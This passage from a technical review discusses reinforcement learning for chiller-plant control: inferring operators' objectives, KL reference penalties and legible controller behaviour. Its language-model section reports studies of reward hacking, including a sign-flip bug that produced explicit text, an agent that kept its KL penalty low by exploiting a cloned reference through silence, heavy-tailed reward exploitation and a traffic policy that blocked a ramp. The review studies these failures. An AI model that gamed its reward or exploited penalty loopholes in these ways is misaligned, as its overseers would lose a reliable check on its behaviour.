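None of these methods checks the day's operation as a whole. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) points out that offline learning can't discover operations missing from the data but can combine parts of recorded operations into a better sequence. For example, a learned policy might combine the morning shift's way of starting the chillers with the night shift's way of running the towers, producing a sequence that no operator has seen, even though each move is familiar to some of them.

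### Inferring the operators' objective

Operators may have good reasons for avoiding an action that saves electricity. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) gives the example of equipment wear, a cost that is hard to quantify, and infers the planner's unstated objective from past plans. Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar for control by looking for the reward that would explain the recorded actions.

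In *Using process data to generate an optimal control policy*, Mowbray, Smith and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the setpoint and how long an error has lasted. They also assume that the recorded controller was "noisily optimal", meaning that a run becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward increases. Their algorithm starts with guessed weights, trains a policy on the resulting reward, compares the policy's average features with the recorded ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

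On a simulated reactor, the algorithm came close to matching all six features in four rounds. The recorded controller was a PID controller, so this only shows the method can recover the behavior of a fixed rule. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to plants that switch between operating modes, but its demonstrations also came from automatic controllers, in this case a learned controller and PI control.

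Operators' habits make the inference harder. Applied to the three chiller decisions, the same assumption implies that leaving the chiller off is worth 3.7 more to operators than starting it and raising the setpoint, because ln(0.80/0.02) = 3.7. Judged by electricity savings, leaving it off is worth 3 less. The method would therefore infer a hidden penalty of 6.7 for the rare action. This could reflect wear from extra starts, or operators may simply never have thought of the alternative. The data look the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the operators. If the drawback is real, the reward should include it, so that it also guides the controller in conditions that no operator has faced.

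### Uniform data and bad habits

Well-run plants produce poor training data because they typically operate only within a narrow range of conditions, as Park, Shim and Lee note of chemical plants in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes*. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* also lists limited historical data as an obstacle. The Industrial Benchmark datasets are more varied, largely because they include random actions on a scale that no plant manager would allow.

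The invented plant is an extreme case, since years of data at 26 °C contain no information about electricity use at 24 °C. Operators could run the plant at 25 °C for a week, then at 24 °C, while watching the lift. This would give the model data to learn from and familiarize the operators with those temperatures. Refitting the reference policy to the new data would then allow more of the savings.

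Cloning also copies mistakes. Suppose the night shift starts the second chiller at five every morning because a former supervisor wanted it that way. The reference policy will include the early start, and the learned controller will keep it unless the savings from changing it outweigh the penalty. Durkin and colleagues may have seen something similar in a simulated reactor, where their offline policies settled slightly away from the target. Some of the PI controllers in their data were so cautious that the reactor didn't reach its target within 100 hours, and the policies may partly have copied this.

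Park and colleagues mention that engineers can inspect the data for hazardous or undesirable actions before training. In the chiller plant, engineers could delete the five o'clock starts from the data, but the operators would still expect them, and on the first morning without one the night shift may think the controller has failed. The plant should therefore tell operators which habits it has removed, and preferably change the written procedure first. Operators may also object to a controller that copies their practice faithfully. Air traffic controllers have rejected their own past solutions when these appeared to come from a computer.

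## What language-model training shows about reference penalties

Language-model developers have used reference penalties far more widely than process engineers have. Their work covers several ways a penalty can fail, some of which could also happen in a plant.

### The same penalty in two settings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would choose. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

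Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an early version of this at OpenAI. They trained the model on

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, and ρ is the model before this training. Averaged over answers, the second part is β times KL(π‖ρ), the same reference penalty as in the chiller plant, with β in place of λ.

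The penalty was used to keep some randomness in the output, to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were meaningful, and to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the team hadn't asked people to judge. Without the penalty, a model trained toward positive sentiment continued a story with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With it, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time.

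| | Language model | Plant controller |
|---|---|---|
| What the reference is | The model before reinforcement learning | A clone of the operators' recorded practice |
| How well the engineer knows it | Exactly, from a saved copy | Only as an estimate from the historian |
| What the penalty guards against | Errors in the reward model, incoherent text | Unfamiliar moves, overrated actions that no one has tried |
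| Who has to predict the result | Usually no one, since readers judge the finished text | Operators, before each move |

Research on reference penalties in language-model training mostly measures whether the penalty prevents bad behavior, rather than whether people can anticipate the model, because no one has to guess a chatbot's next word.

Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same penalty weight β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the original model. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL divergence and adjusted β after each update, raising it by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowering it by up to 2% if it was below. The target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). A plant engineer could adjust λ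 in the same way.

A bug in the same project showed that a model can stay close to its reference and still behave badly. The bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training favored text that people disliked while keeping it natural. The model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text regardless of the prompt. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A controller with a sign error in its reward could waste electricity while its trends looked normal.

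### A clone can't rule out what it hasn't seen

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a penalty protects much less when the reference is a model of someone's behavior. Suppose the operators in the invented plant never switch off all the tower fans on a summer afternoon. A clone trained on limited data might still give that action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A controller that matched the clone exactly would have zero distance from it, even though its distance from the operators would be infinite.

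The problem is worst in new situations. Imagine an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis consistent with the records. One hypothesis is that operators always act as they have so far. Another is that they do so until the outdoor temperature first exceeds 40 °C, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. If it has never been that hot, the records fit both hypotheses equally well, so the imitator has to give the second some weight, say 1 in 1,000. From the first day above 40 °C, a controller can act as if the second hypothesis were true, and its total penalty for doing so is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, however long it continues.

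Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on this penalty that depends on how simple the new event and the reward are to describe, not on the amount of training data. More records leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly.

They tested part of the argument in written conversations where Mixtral, an open language model, played a student and a trained agent played the teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was also the reference, and a hard limit kept the agent's total distance from it to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

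With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies and so more reward. Most of the penalty came from the first few replies. Once the conversation contained several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no penalty. With 10 nats, the agent was silent only part of the time.

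GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. The agents had become less familiar but easier to predict. GPT-3.5 rated the original as more complex or unpredictable than the 10-nat agent in 71% of comparisons and than the 20-nat agent in 96%.

Longer conversations with the same total limit reduced the average distance per token, but the silences were about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with a limit of 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total distance instead of the distance per token.

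The invented plant could have the same weakness, because a clone that receives the previous setpoint tends to repeat it. Suppose the clone gives a jump from 26 to 21 °C a probability of 1 in 10,000. The jump adds 9.2 nats to the penalty, but the clone may then give a high probability to staying at 21 °C, just as Mixtral did to further silence. If it gives "hold" a probability of 286 in 288, each further step adds only 0.007 nats. Over a 30-day month, the penalty averages 0.008 nats per step, compared with 0.007 for a controller that never left 26 °C.

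The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no one can build, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested were too weak to show the full failure. A small network that maps 50 readings to 12 settings may never find such a loophole. But a clone's predictions will still be uncertain in conditions missing from its training data, and training will favor any high-reward actions the clone doesn't rule out.

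Their remedy is a more cautious reference. It considers every model of the demonstrator that remains plausible, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks for help with the probability left over. Suppose three clones of the chiller operators disagree on the first day above 40 °C:

| | Leave second chiller off | Start early | Start early and raise setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
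| Clone A | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Clone B | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Clone C | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| Lowest | 30% | 5% | 2% |

The lowest values add up to 37%, so the reference would hand the decision to the operator the other 63% of the time. If the operators' true policy is among the plausible models, this reference is at least as strict as their own policy. However, no one knows how to compute the full version. Cohen and colleagues think a group of models might be a step toward it, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where failure could be catastrophic, because the group may not cover every plausible behavior.

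### Rare, extreme rewards

A penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the training reward as the sum of a true value and an error. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the reference and gaining no true value.

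The policy does this by very rarely taking an action with a very high score. Suppose that under the reference, scores above t occur with probability 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 10 to the average score, with a penalty of 0.15 nats. Getting a score above a million one time in 100,000 also adds about 10, but the penalty is only 0.0003 nats. If the probability fell exponentially instead, as e⁻ᵗ, the penalty for each of these policies would be about 10 nats, so the policy could no longer keep the penalty small this way.

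To see whether this happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but found only very improbable ones. Using the best of these 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the reference model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Other researchers have still seen true quality fall as training raised the reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the text, whereas their positive result assumes that the two are independent.

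A controller that earns reward for using less electricity is fairly safe from this problem, because it can't save more than the plant's total use. A reward that divides the cooling delivered by the electricity used is riskier, because a faulty electricity meter reading close to zero makes the ratio enormous. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this, but it can also hide real extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that would then ignore huge losses. In a plant, the engineer could cap the reward for savings at what is physically possible and leave the penalty for damaged equipment uncapped.

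### Small differences that add up

The penalties described so far compare actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for comparing the states that a policy visits, because small differences in action can accumulate. Suppose the invented plant also had a tank of chilled water for hot afternoons. Every five minutes, a controller might draw 0.5% of the tank's capacity more than the operators would. No single draw would look odd, but after six hours the tank would be 36 percentage points emptier than the operators would have left it.

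In their clearest example, a controller sets the insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The training reward emphasizes the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health. The reference is a clone of a PID controller, as it might be in a plant. In their illustration, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference takes similar actions but lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

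To penalize the states as well, they run both policies in simulation and train a second network to tell their states and actions apart. From its output, they estimate

ln( μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) )

where μ(s, a) is how often the controller is in state s and takes action a, and μ_ref(s, a) is the same for the reference. Training subtracts a multiple of this estimate from the reward. The controller therefore loses reward wherever the reference seldom goes, even if the last action that took it there was normal.

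Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on three simulated control tasks. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the training reward leaves out the political consequences. In the traffic task, the policy drives some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway, and the training reward is the average speed of all cars. Without a penalty, the policy permanently stopped a car on the ramp, which blocked the cars behind it but sped up the highway traffic.

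The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best weight for each method. Values closer to zero are better.

| | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| The reference itself | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
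| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

Both penalties prevented the worst behavior. In the glucose task, only the penalty on states and actions improved on the reference, while in traffic the two penalties were close. The best weights came from checking the true reward, which an engineer may not have. The choice of weight matters, since the penalty on states and actions scored −127.3 thousand in the glucose task at 20 times its best weight, well below the reference.

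Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, the average of μ/μ_ref − 1 over what the controller does. This measure grows with the ratio itself, and KL with its logarithm. A state that is 1,000 times more common under the controller than under the reference adds about 1,000 to the first average and 6.9 to the second. If the training reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, they prove that

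true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( training gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

with each gain in standard deviations of its own reward. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the training reward has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee any true improvement. They prove that penalties on actions alone can't give such a guarantee in general.

Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors when it covers visited states. A chi-squared penalty is much harder to exploit. In the example with scores above 1,000, it would be about 100,000 instead of 0.15. The chi-squared penalty limits the gain from heavy-tailed errors as long as their variance is finite.

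Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for language models, a KL penalty on actions equals one on states, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each piece of text. In a plant, many sequences of moves lead to the same water temperature, and the weather changes every day. Good results with action penalties in language models are therefore weak evidence that these penalties will work in a plant.

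A state penalty would catch the controller that jumps to 21 °C and stays there, because the penalty applies to every hour spent at a temperature the clone seldom reaches on its own. But it requires a simulator, and like the action penalty, it rules out anything the reference never does.

### When a program can check the answer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typical in RLHF, because a model that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Many developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and their use of the penalty there varies.

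*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues for dropping the penalty when answers can be checked. Training then needs no learned reward model, so the penalty has less to guard against, and dropping it saves the memory and computation that the reference model would take. DAPO, a training method for long reasoning, also leaves the penalty out. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), this is because the model can acceptably move away from its starting point during such training. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) sets the weight to zero for simplicity. Other papers keep the penalty to stabilize training, including the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) and *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), which uses a small weight.

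There is less evidence on readability. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained a translation model without the penalty. The responses first got shorter, then fluctuated and tended to grow longer. Much of the gain in translation quality came before they lengthened, so the extra text probably wasn't the main cause. The experiment measured the length of the responses, not whether people could follow them. The BlueLM developers kept the KL penalty but still added separate penalties for badly formatted and repetitive answers, which suggests that closeness to the reference didn't ensure readable output.

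Electricity use is also easy to check, so a plant with a reliable meter has less need for the penalty to protect against reward errors. But the penalty also keeps the controller familiar to operators, and that purpose doesn't depend on how accurate the reward is. So the reason for dropping the penalty in mathematics doesn't apply to a plant where people have to follow each move.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes a compromise, weighting the penalty by how certain the reference model is in each state. On addition problems, this worked better than the standard penalty. In a plant, it would give the controller the most freedom in conditions where the clone is unsure, such as the first day above 40 °C. That freedom may help a language model search for answers, but operators are also least prepared for those conditions. The plant would do better to return control to the written sequence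 of operations when they occur.

### Measuring distance in a plant

Engineers should add up the distance from the reference over a whole day or simulated run, and report the worst day and the largest single step along with the average. Suppose one controller departs from the reference by 0.01 nats at each of its 288 daily steps, and another departs by 2.88 nats once a day and otherwise matches it exactly. Both average 0.01 nats per step. The first may be impossible to tell from the operators, but once a day the second takes an action to which the clone gives a probability below 6%.

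A small total doesn't prove that behavior is unchanged either, because the clone may be wrong or the controller's behavior may have changed through a single step that adds little to the total. The engineer should therefore also compare how the plant runs under each policy, for example the hours spent at each water temperature, the number of chiller starts, and how long lift stays near its minimum. The test days should include conditions missing from the historian, since the distance from the clone is least informative there.

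The network that Laidlaw and colleagues use in training could also serve as a test. The engineer would train a small program to tell the controller's days from the operators' days under similar weather and load, then try it on days it hasn't seen. If it is right far more than half the time, the engineer should find out which readings distinguish the controller from the operators and show those trends to the operators before approving the controller.

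## Making the controller's goal readable from its moves

Even when a controller stays close to operators' practice, they may not be able to tell what it will do next, because the same familiar move can begin different plans. Suppose the load in the hypothetical chiller plant is rising toward the capacity of the only running chiller. The controller can run the cooling towers harder, so that chiller can carry a little more, or it can start a second chiller. Operators want to know in advance which it will do.

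### Likely moves and telling moves

Dragan and colleagues treat predictability and legibility as inferences in opposite directions, one from goal to move and the other from move to goal. As probabilities, they are:

predictability of a move = P(move | goal)

legibility of a move = P(goal | move)

Bayes' rule turns the first probability into the second:

P(goal | move) = P(move | goal) · P(goal) / Σ P(move | goal′) · P(goal′)

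The sum covers every goal the observer thinks possible. Dragan and Srinivasa use handwriting to illustrate the difference between predictable and legible motion. People expect a diary to be in its owner's quick everyday handwriting, but the owner writes more carefully for other readers.

Say the operator considers both plans equally likely, and the controller has three possible first moves. These probabilities are invented:

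| First move | If it will run the towers harder | If it will start a second chiller | Operator's belief in the tower plan afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the setpoint by 0.5 °C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Lower the setpoint by 1 °C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Leave it alone | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The half-degree cut is the most predictable first move under the tower plan, but it is also fairly common before a chiller start, so an operator who sees it can be only 67% sure that the controller is following the tower plan. The full-degree cut is a third as likely as the half-degree cut under the tower plan, but it is more legible because it is ten times as likely under that plan as before a chiller start.

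The most predictable move is sometimes also the most legible. If the controller plans to start the second chiller, leaving the setpoint alone is both the most likely move and the one that best reveals the plan, with a probability of 0.77.

The operator's reading of a move also depends on what they believed beforehand. An operator who was already 80% sure that a second chiller was coming would give the tower plan a 33% probability after the half-degree cut and 71% after the full-degree cut.

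### A cost-based model of the observer

To train for legibility, an engineer needs P(move | goal) for every move. Dragan and Srinivasa get it for robots by assuming that people expect efficient motion. They give each path ξ a cost C(ξ), such as the sum of its squared velocities, and treat costly paths as exponentially less likely:

P(ξ) ∝ exp( −C(ξ) )

The most predictable path to a goal is therefore the cheapest one. With the squared-velocity cost and no obstacles, that is a straight line.

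For legibility, let S be the starting point, Q the point the hand has reached, and V_G the lowest cost of getting to goal G from a given point. Then, to a good approximation,

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp( V_G(S) − V_G(Q) ) · P(G)

A goal becomes more likely when the motion reduces the remaining cost of reaching it. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when comparing goals. If the motion has cut the remaining cost by 3 for a green object and by 2 for a red one, green is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as red, which gives green a probability of 73%.

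The score for a whole path is the average probability of the true goal, G*, along the way:

legibility = Σ (T − t) · P(G* | path up to t) / Σ (T − t)

T is the duration, and the weight T − t makes clarity early in the motion count most. Dragan and Srinivasa start from the most predictable path and adjust it repeatedly to raise this score. These adjustments bend the hand's path away from the other object, although nobody programmed the method to exaggerate.

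When there is an obstacle, the legible path passes closer to it than people would expect, because that makes the goal clearer. A plant controller trained on a legibility score might run nearer to the chillers' minimum lift for the same reason, so the engineer should enforce equipment limits separately and never relax them to gain legibility.

### What people recognized

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two scores with 432 people recruited online. Each person watched a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm reach for one of two objects close together. For each, they made one path that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility.

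Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. The predictable path scored 0.8 higher on average than the legible one. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the target. On a score that rewards early correct answers, the legible path averaged 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73. Random guessing would average 2.5. Both effects were small, and the choice of path explained about 2% of the variation in each measure.

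The path designed to make the robot HERB predictable matched people's expectations no better than its legible path. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One person expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The model failed here because its cost function didn't reflect what these observers expected. Plants may have the same problem, since operators on different shifts may also expect different things.

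Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also reports a study in which people worked beside a robot. Legible motion led to more effective and fluent teamwork than predictable motion, which in turn did better than motion that only avoided collisions and reached the target. The gap between legible and predictable motion was the smaller of the two, so most of the benefit may come from moving as people expect.

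### The limit on exaggeration

The legibility score has a flaw. If the two objects are one unit to the left and right of center and the hand moves x units to the right, the squared distances to the objects differ by 4x, which keeps growing however far the hand goes. A model that compares only these two goals therefore assigns ever higher probability to the right-hand object, even when the hand has gone so far that a person watching would think something was wrong with the robot.

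Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore maximize legibility only among paths whose cost stays below a limit, β. They call this set of paths a trust region because they don't trust their model of the observer outside it. In their 2014 paper, they compared the most predictable path with paths generated under six limits, doubling from 10 to 320, using the moving point and usable data from 297 participants. Legibility rose until β = 40 and then stopped improving. They had predicted that it would fall at higher limits, but it didn't fall significantly.

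The scores suggested a reason, as people at β = 320 tended either to guess almost at once or to wait until the end. The researchers then showed 90 more people only the first half of the motion and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. People guessed correctly more often and were more confident at β = 40 than at either extreme. At 320, they were also much more likely to think that the point was heading for neither object.

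When the controller is following neither plan, the cause is usually a fault. Suppose the operator assigns a 2% chance to a failed sensor and 49% to each of the two plans. The operator also thinks a failed sensor would produce a half-degree cut with probability 0.1, a full-degree cut with probability 0.5 and a five-degree cut with probability 0.2.

| First move | Belief in the tower plan, if only two plans are possible | Belief in a fault, if faults are possible too |
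|---|---|---|
| Lower by 0.5 °C | 67% | 0.5% |
| Lower by 1 °C | 91% | 8% |
| Lower by 5 °C | 91% | 88% |

The last row assumes that the five-degree cut has probability 0.001 under the tower plan and 0.0001 under the chiller plan. In the two-plan model, this cut is as legible as the full-degree cut, but an operator who considers faults would probably switch to manual. Even the full-degree cut quadruples the operator's suspicion of a fault. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the observer's list of possible goals may not contain the real one. An engineer who trains for legibility should include "something is broken" in that list.

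Exaggeration can also fail at moderate levels. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (2018), Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles. When the researchers asked them to make their target clear to someone watching, their reaches took 750 milliseconds instead of 650 and many changed their grasp, but they hardly exaggerated the path.

The researchers then showed 30 people videos of a simulated robot arm using different combinations of these cues. Each person's score was the fraction of the video they watched before guessing correctly, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower is better. The score was 0.53 with no cues and 0.63 with exaggeration alone. Slower motion with a changed grasp scored 0.46, and adding the other two cues, exaggeration and an earlier opening of the hand, gave the best score, 0.44.

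The screen gave poor depth perception, which may have hurt exaggeration in particular. The score also divides by the length of the video, which probably favors slow motion. Still, the changed grasp suggests a different kind of cue can work better than more of the same movement.

In a chiller plant, for instance, starting the second chiller's pump a few minutes early makes sense under only one of the two plans, so the operator would learn more from that than from any change in the setpoint.

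### Rewarding low randomness

A different approach ignores goals and makes the controller's behavior less random. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call theirs predictability-aware reinforcement learning, or PARL. It maximizes

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] − k · h

where h is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state, and k is a weight. Training needs a reward at each step, so they have to divide h among the steps. The natural way is to compute the uncertainty about the next state from each state x. But this also depends on the policy's own random choices, which change throughout training. They use a substitute that depends only on the state x and the action u:

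s(x, u) = −Σ P(y | x, u) ln P(y | x, u)

The sum runs over the possible next states y. In Bloor and colleagues' toy process, "high coolant" lowers the temperature nine times in ten, so s = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33. An action with only one possible outcome has s = 0, and one with two equally likely outcomes has s = 0.69. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that if a deterministic policy minimizes the average of s, it also minimizes the entropy rate.

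Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the agent trains a second network to predict the next state. The penalty at each step is the logarithm of that network's squared error, so worse predictions lead to a larger penalty.

The tests used simulated walking and running robots, with ten agents trained for each weight. The table gives average reward, with the entropy rate in brackets. A lower entropy rate is better, and it can be negative because the quantities are continuous.

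| Weight k | Cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,192 (0.82) | 3,145 (0.74) | 3,014 (0.52) |
| 0.05 | 5,116 (0.27) | 3,414 (−0.16) | 3,185 (0.27) |
| 0.25 | 5,687 (−0.37) | 1,794 (−1.51) | 1,612 (−4.77) |
| 0.5 | 4,463 (−0.97) | 1,212 (−1.98) | 1,218 (−6.44) |

A small weight reduced the randomness with almost no loss of reward. Rewards varied by more than 1,000 between runs, so the apparent gains at k = 0.05 may be due to chance. At k = 0.5, the walker and the ant lost about 60% of their reward. The ant lost reward even though its runs lasted longer (986 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 808), so it may have become predictable largely by moving less.

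On a simulated highway, agents trained with the penalty drove more slowly and stopped overtaking. They lasted longer without a crash, so their total reward rose from 18.9 to about 21, even though they received less reward per step. In another task, an agent could give up 5% of its reward to switch off a moving obstacle. Ordinary agents tried to dodge it, while the PARL agents consistently switched it off.

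A plant controller trained this way would probably avoid operating points where the plant responds erratically, for example near the load at which a chiller cycles on and off. This would help operators. However, in a simulator without random disturbances, the current state and action fully determine the next state, so s is zero for every action and the only remaining penalty comes from the forecasting network's errors. The engineer would have to add realistic weather and sensor noise for the penalty to be of much use.

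Low randomness also helps only an observer who has learned the pattern. If the controller goes to 21 °C whenever one bearing temperature passes 60 °C, its behavior is regular, but to an operator who never looks at that reading, the setpoint will seem to drop at random. Learning takes longer if the pattern depends on rare conditions, since someone who works one shift in three might see only two heat-wave afternoons a year. Jarne Ornia and colleagues used networks rather than people to measure predictability.

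Asking operators whether the controller feels predictable may not reveal whether they can predict its behavior. In the experiments in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), making a system more random made people's predictions less accurate but did not reduce their sense that the system was predictable.

### Legible policies for sequences of decisions

Several groups have extended legibility from single motions to the kind of step-by-step decision problem that reinforcement learning solves. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give the agent a different reward for this purpose. For goal n, an action a in state x earns

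r_leg(x, a) = P( goal n | x, a )

and the agent maximizes the sum of these rewards over time. In the chiller example, the half-degree cut would earn 0.67 and the full degree 0.91. With equally likely goals, Faria and colleagues simplify the formula to P((x, a) | goal n). An engineer who copies this has to keep dividing by the total over all goals. Without that step, the rewards would be 0.6 and 0.2, and training would favor the predictable move instead of the legible one.

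One study tested teams of two programs that had to collect food items together on a grid. The leader knew the order of the items, and the follower had to infer it from the leader's moves. Across seven grid sizes, with 250 simulated games per condition at each size, teams with a legible leader did as well as or better than teams whose leader took the most efficient route. The follower used Bayes' rule, so it drew the kind of inference that the leader's reward assumes, which an operator might not do.

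*Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) keeps the original task but biases the agent's choices toward actions that help an observer distinguish its policy from a set of others. This suits a plant better than replacing the reward, since the controller still has to save electricity.

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measure how well observed moves fit a goal by dividing the lowest cost of any plan for that goal by the lowest cost of any such plan that includes those moves. If these costs are 10 and 12.5, the ratio is 0.8. Goals with higher ratios are more believable. On standard planning problems, more legible plans were generally less efficient. Some problems allowed much less improvement than others, and the method needed an extra term to keep legibility from outweighing efficiency.

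They also argue that the planner should calculate legibility using the observer's model of the agent, which may be wrong. Suppose the learned controller receives a weather forecast and cools the condenser water ahead of a hot afternoon. An engineer who knows about the forecast would easily understand this, but an operator who thinks the controller receives only current weather data might suspect a bad sensor. In this case, telling operators the controller's inputs could improve legibility more than further training would.

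Observers may also see only part of what happens. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) includes a maze in which the observer can see only three cells. The agent's best route passes through one of them early to reduce the observer's uncertainty, even though the agent then has to cross an empty room. Similarly, in a plant, a move that reveals the controller's goal has to appear on a trend that operators keep on the screen.

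### From robots to plants

These experiments used robots, simulated vehicles, grids and planning puzzles, and none involved a process plant. The closest to control engineering is *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, 2026). A simulated aircraft has to stay near a point on the ground while a second program estimates the aircraft's position and velocity from its steering commands alone. Training rewards the aircraft for staying near the point and for keeping those estimates accurate.

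The research started from a problem that also occurs in the chiller plant. An aircraft circling the target holds a constant bank angle, so its steering commands don't show where on the circle it is. Likewise, when a setpoint stays at 21 °C all afternoon, operators can't tell from it whether the controller is about to change plan.

Over 14,500 simulated flights, the final position estimate was within 10 m in about 90% of flights with the extra reward and 60% without it. The extra reward reduced the tracking reward by about 1%, measured near the top of the range, and training took more than twice as many episodes. However, the second program had an exact copy of the aircraft's policy network. The aircraft still flew roughly a circle, slightly off center, and a person watching would probably not have noticed the difference.

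If training rewards a plant controller whenever a program can identify which plan it is following, the controller could learn signals that operators can't see. For example, it might move the setpoint by 0.02 °C before every chiller start, which the program would detect but operators would not. The engineer can prevent this by giving the program only the signals on the operators' display, rounded as they are there. A stricter method is to fit the program to past operator shifts and then freeze it, so that the controller has to signal a chiller start the way operators' own actions do.

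Defining the goals is harder in a plant than in a robot experiment. A robot hand reaches for one object, whereas the chiller controller has the single objective of saving electricity and no stored plan to run the second chiller. If it resembles Luo and colleagues' system, it also adjusts 12 outputs at once, and these may serve several purposes. An engineer could define the goals by outcome. After each simulated afternoon, a program would label every moment by whether the second chiller was running an hour later, and training would reward the controller when its early moves made that outcome easy to guess. The controller could earn this reward by making the same choice every day, so training has to keep the electricity objective too.

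Plants are also slow, which makes exaggeration less valuable. If the controller repeats the half-degree cut and each cut is independent evidence, the operator's belief in the tower plan rises from 67% to 80% and then 89%. The third cut comes ten minutes after the first, and by then the operator is almost as sure as after a single full-degree cut. Ten minutes is too long for a person reaching toward the same table as a robot, but a control room can often wait that long unless the plant is close to a limit.

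Dragan points out that motion is sometimes a robot's only way to communicate, but a plant controller can also display a forecast on the control room's screens, such as "second chiller at 3:00, setpoint 24 °C until then". For most plants, this is probably a better way to reveal a goal than moves chosen for that purpose. The forecast is useful only if the controller follows it, which training can encourage.

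Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, provide a suitable penalty. Their robots and simulated cars use a prediction model to estimate what others expect them to do, and each planned step k adds

γᵏ · λ · KL( plan ‖ prediction )

to the cost. It has the same form as the reference penalty, with people's expectations in place of their past practice. The factor γᵏ, with γ below 1, gives the next few steps the most weight, because predictions further ahead will change anyway. This lowered the cost of the robots' trajectories. In tests with recorded human drivers, it helped even when only one car used it.

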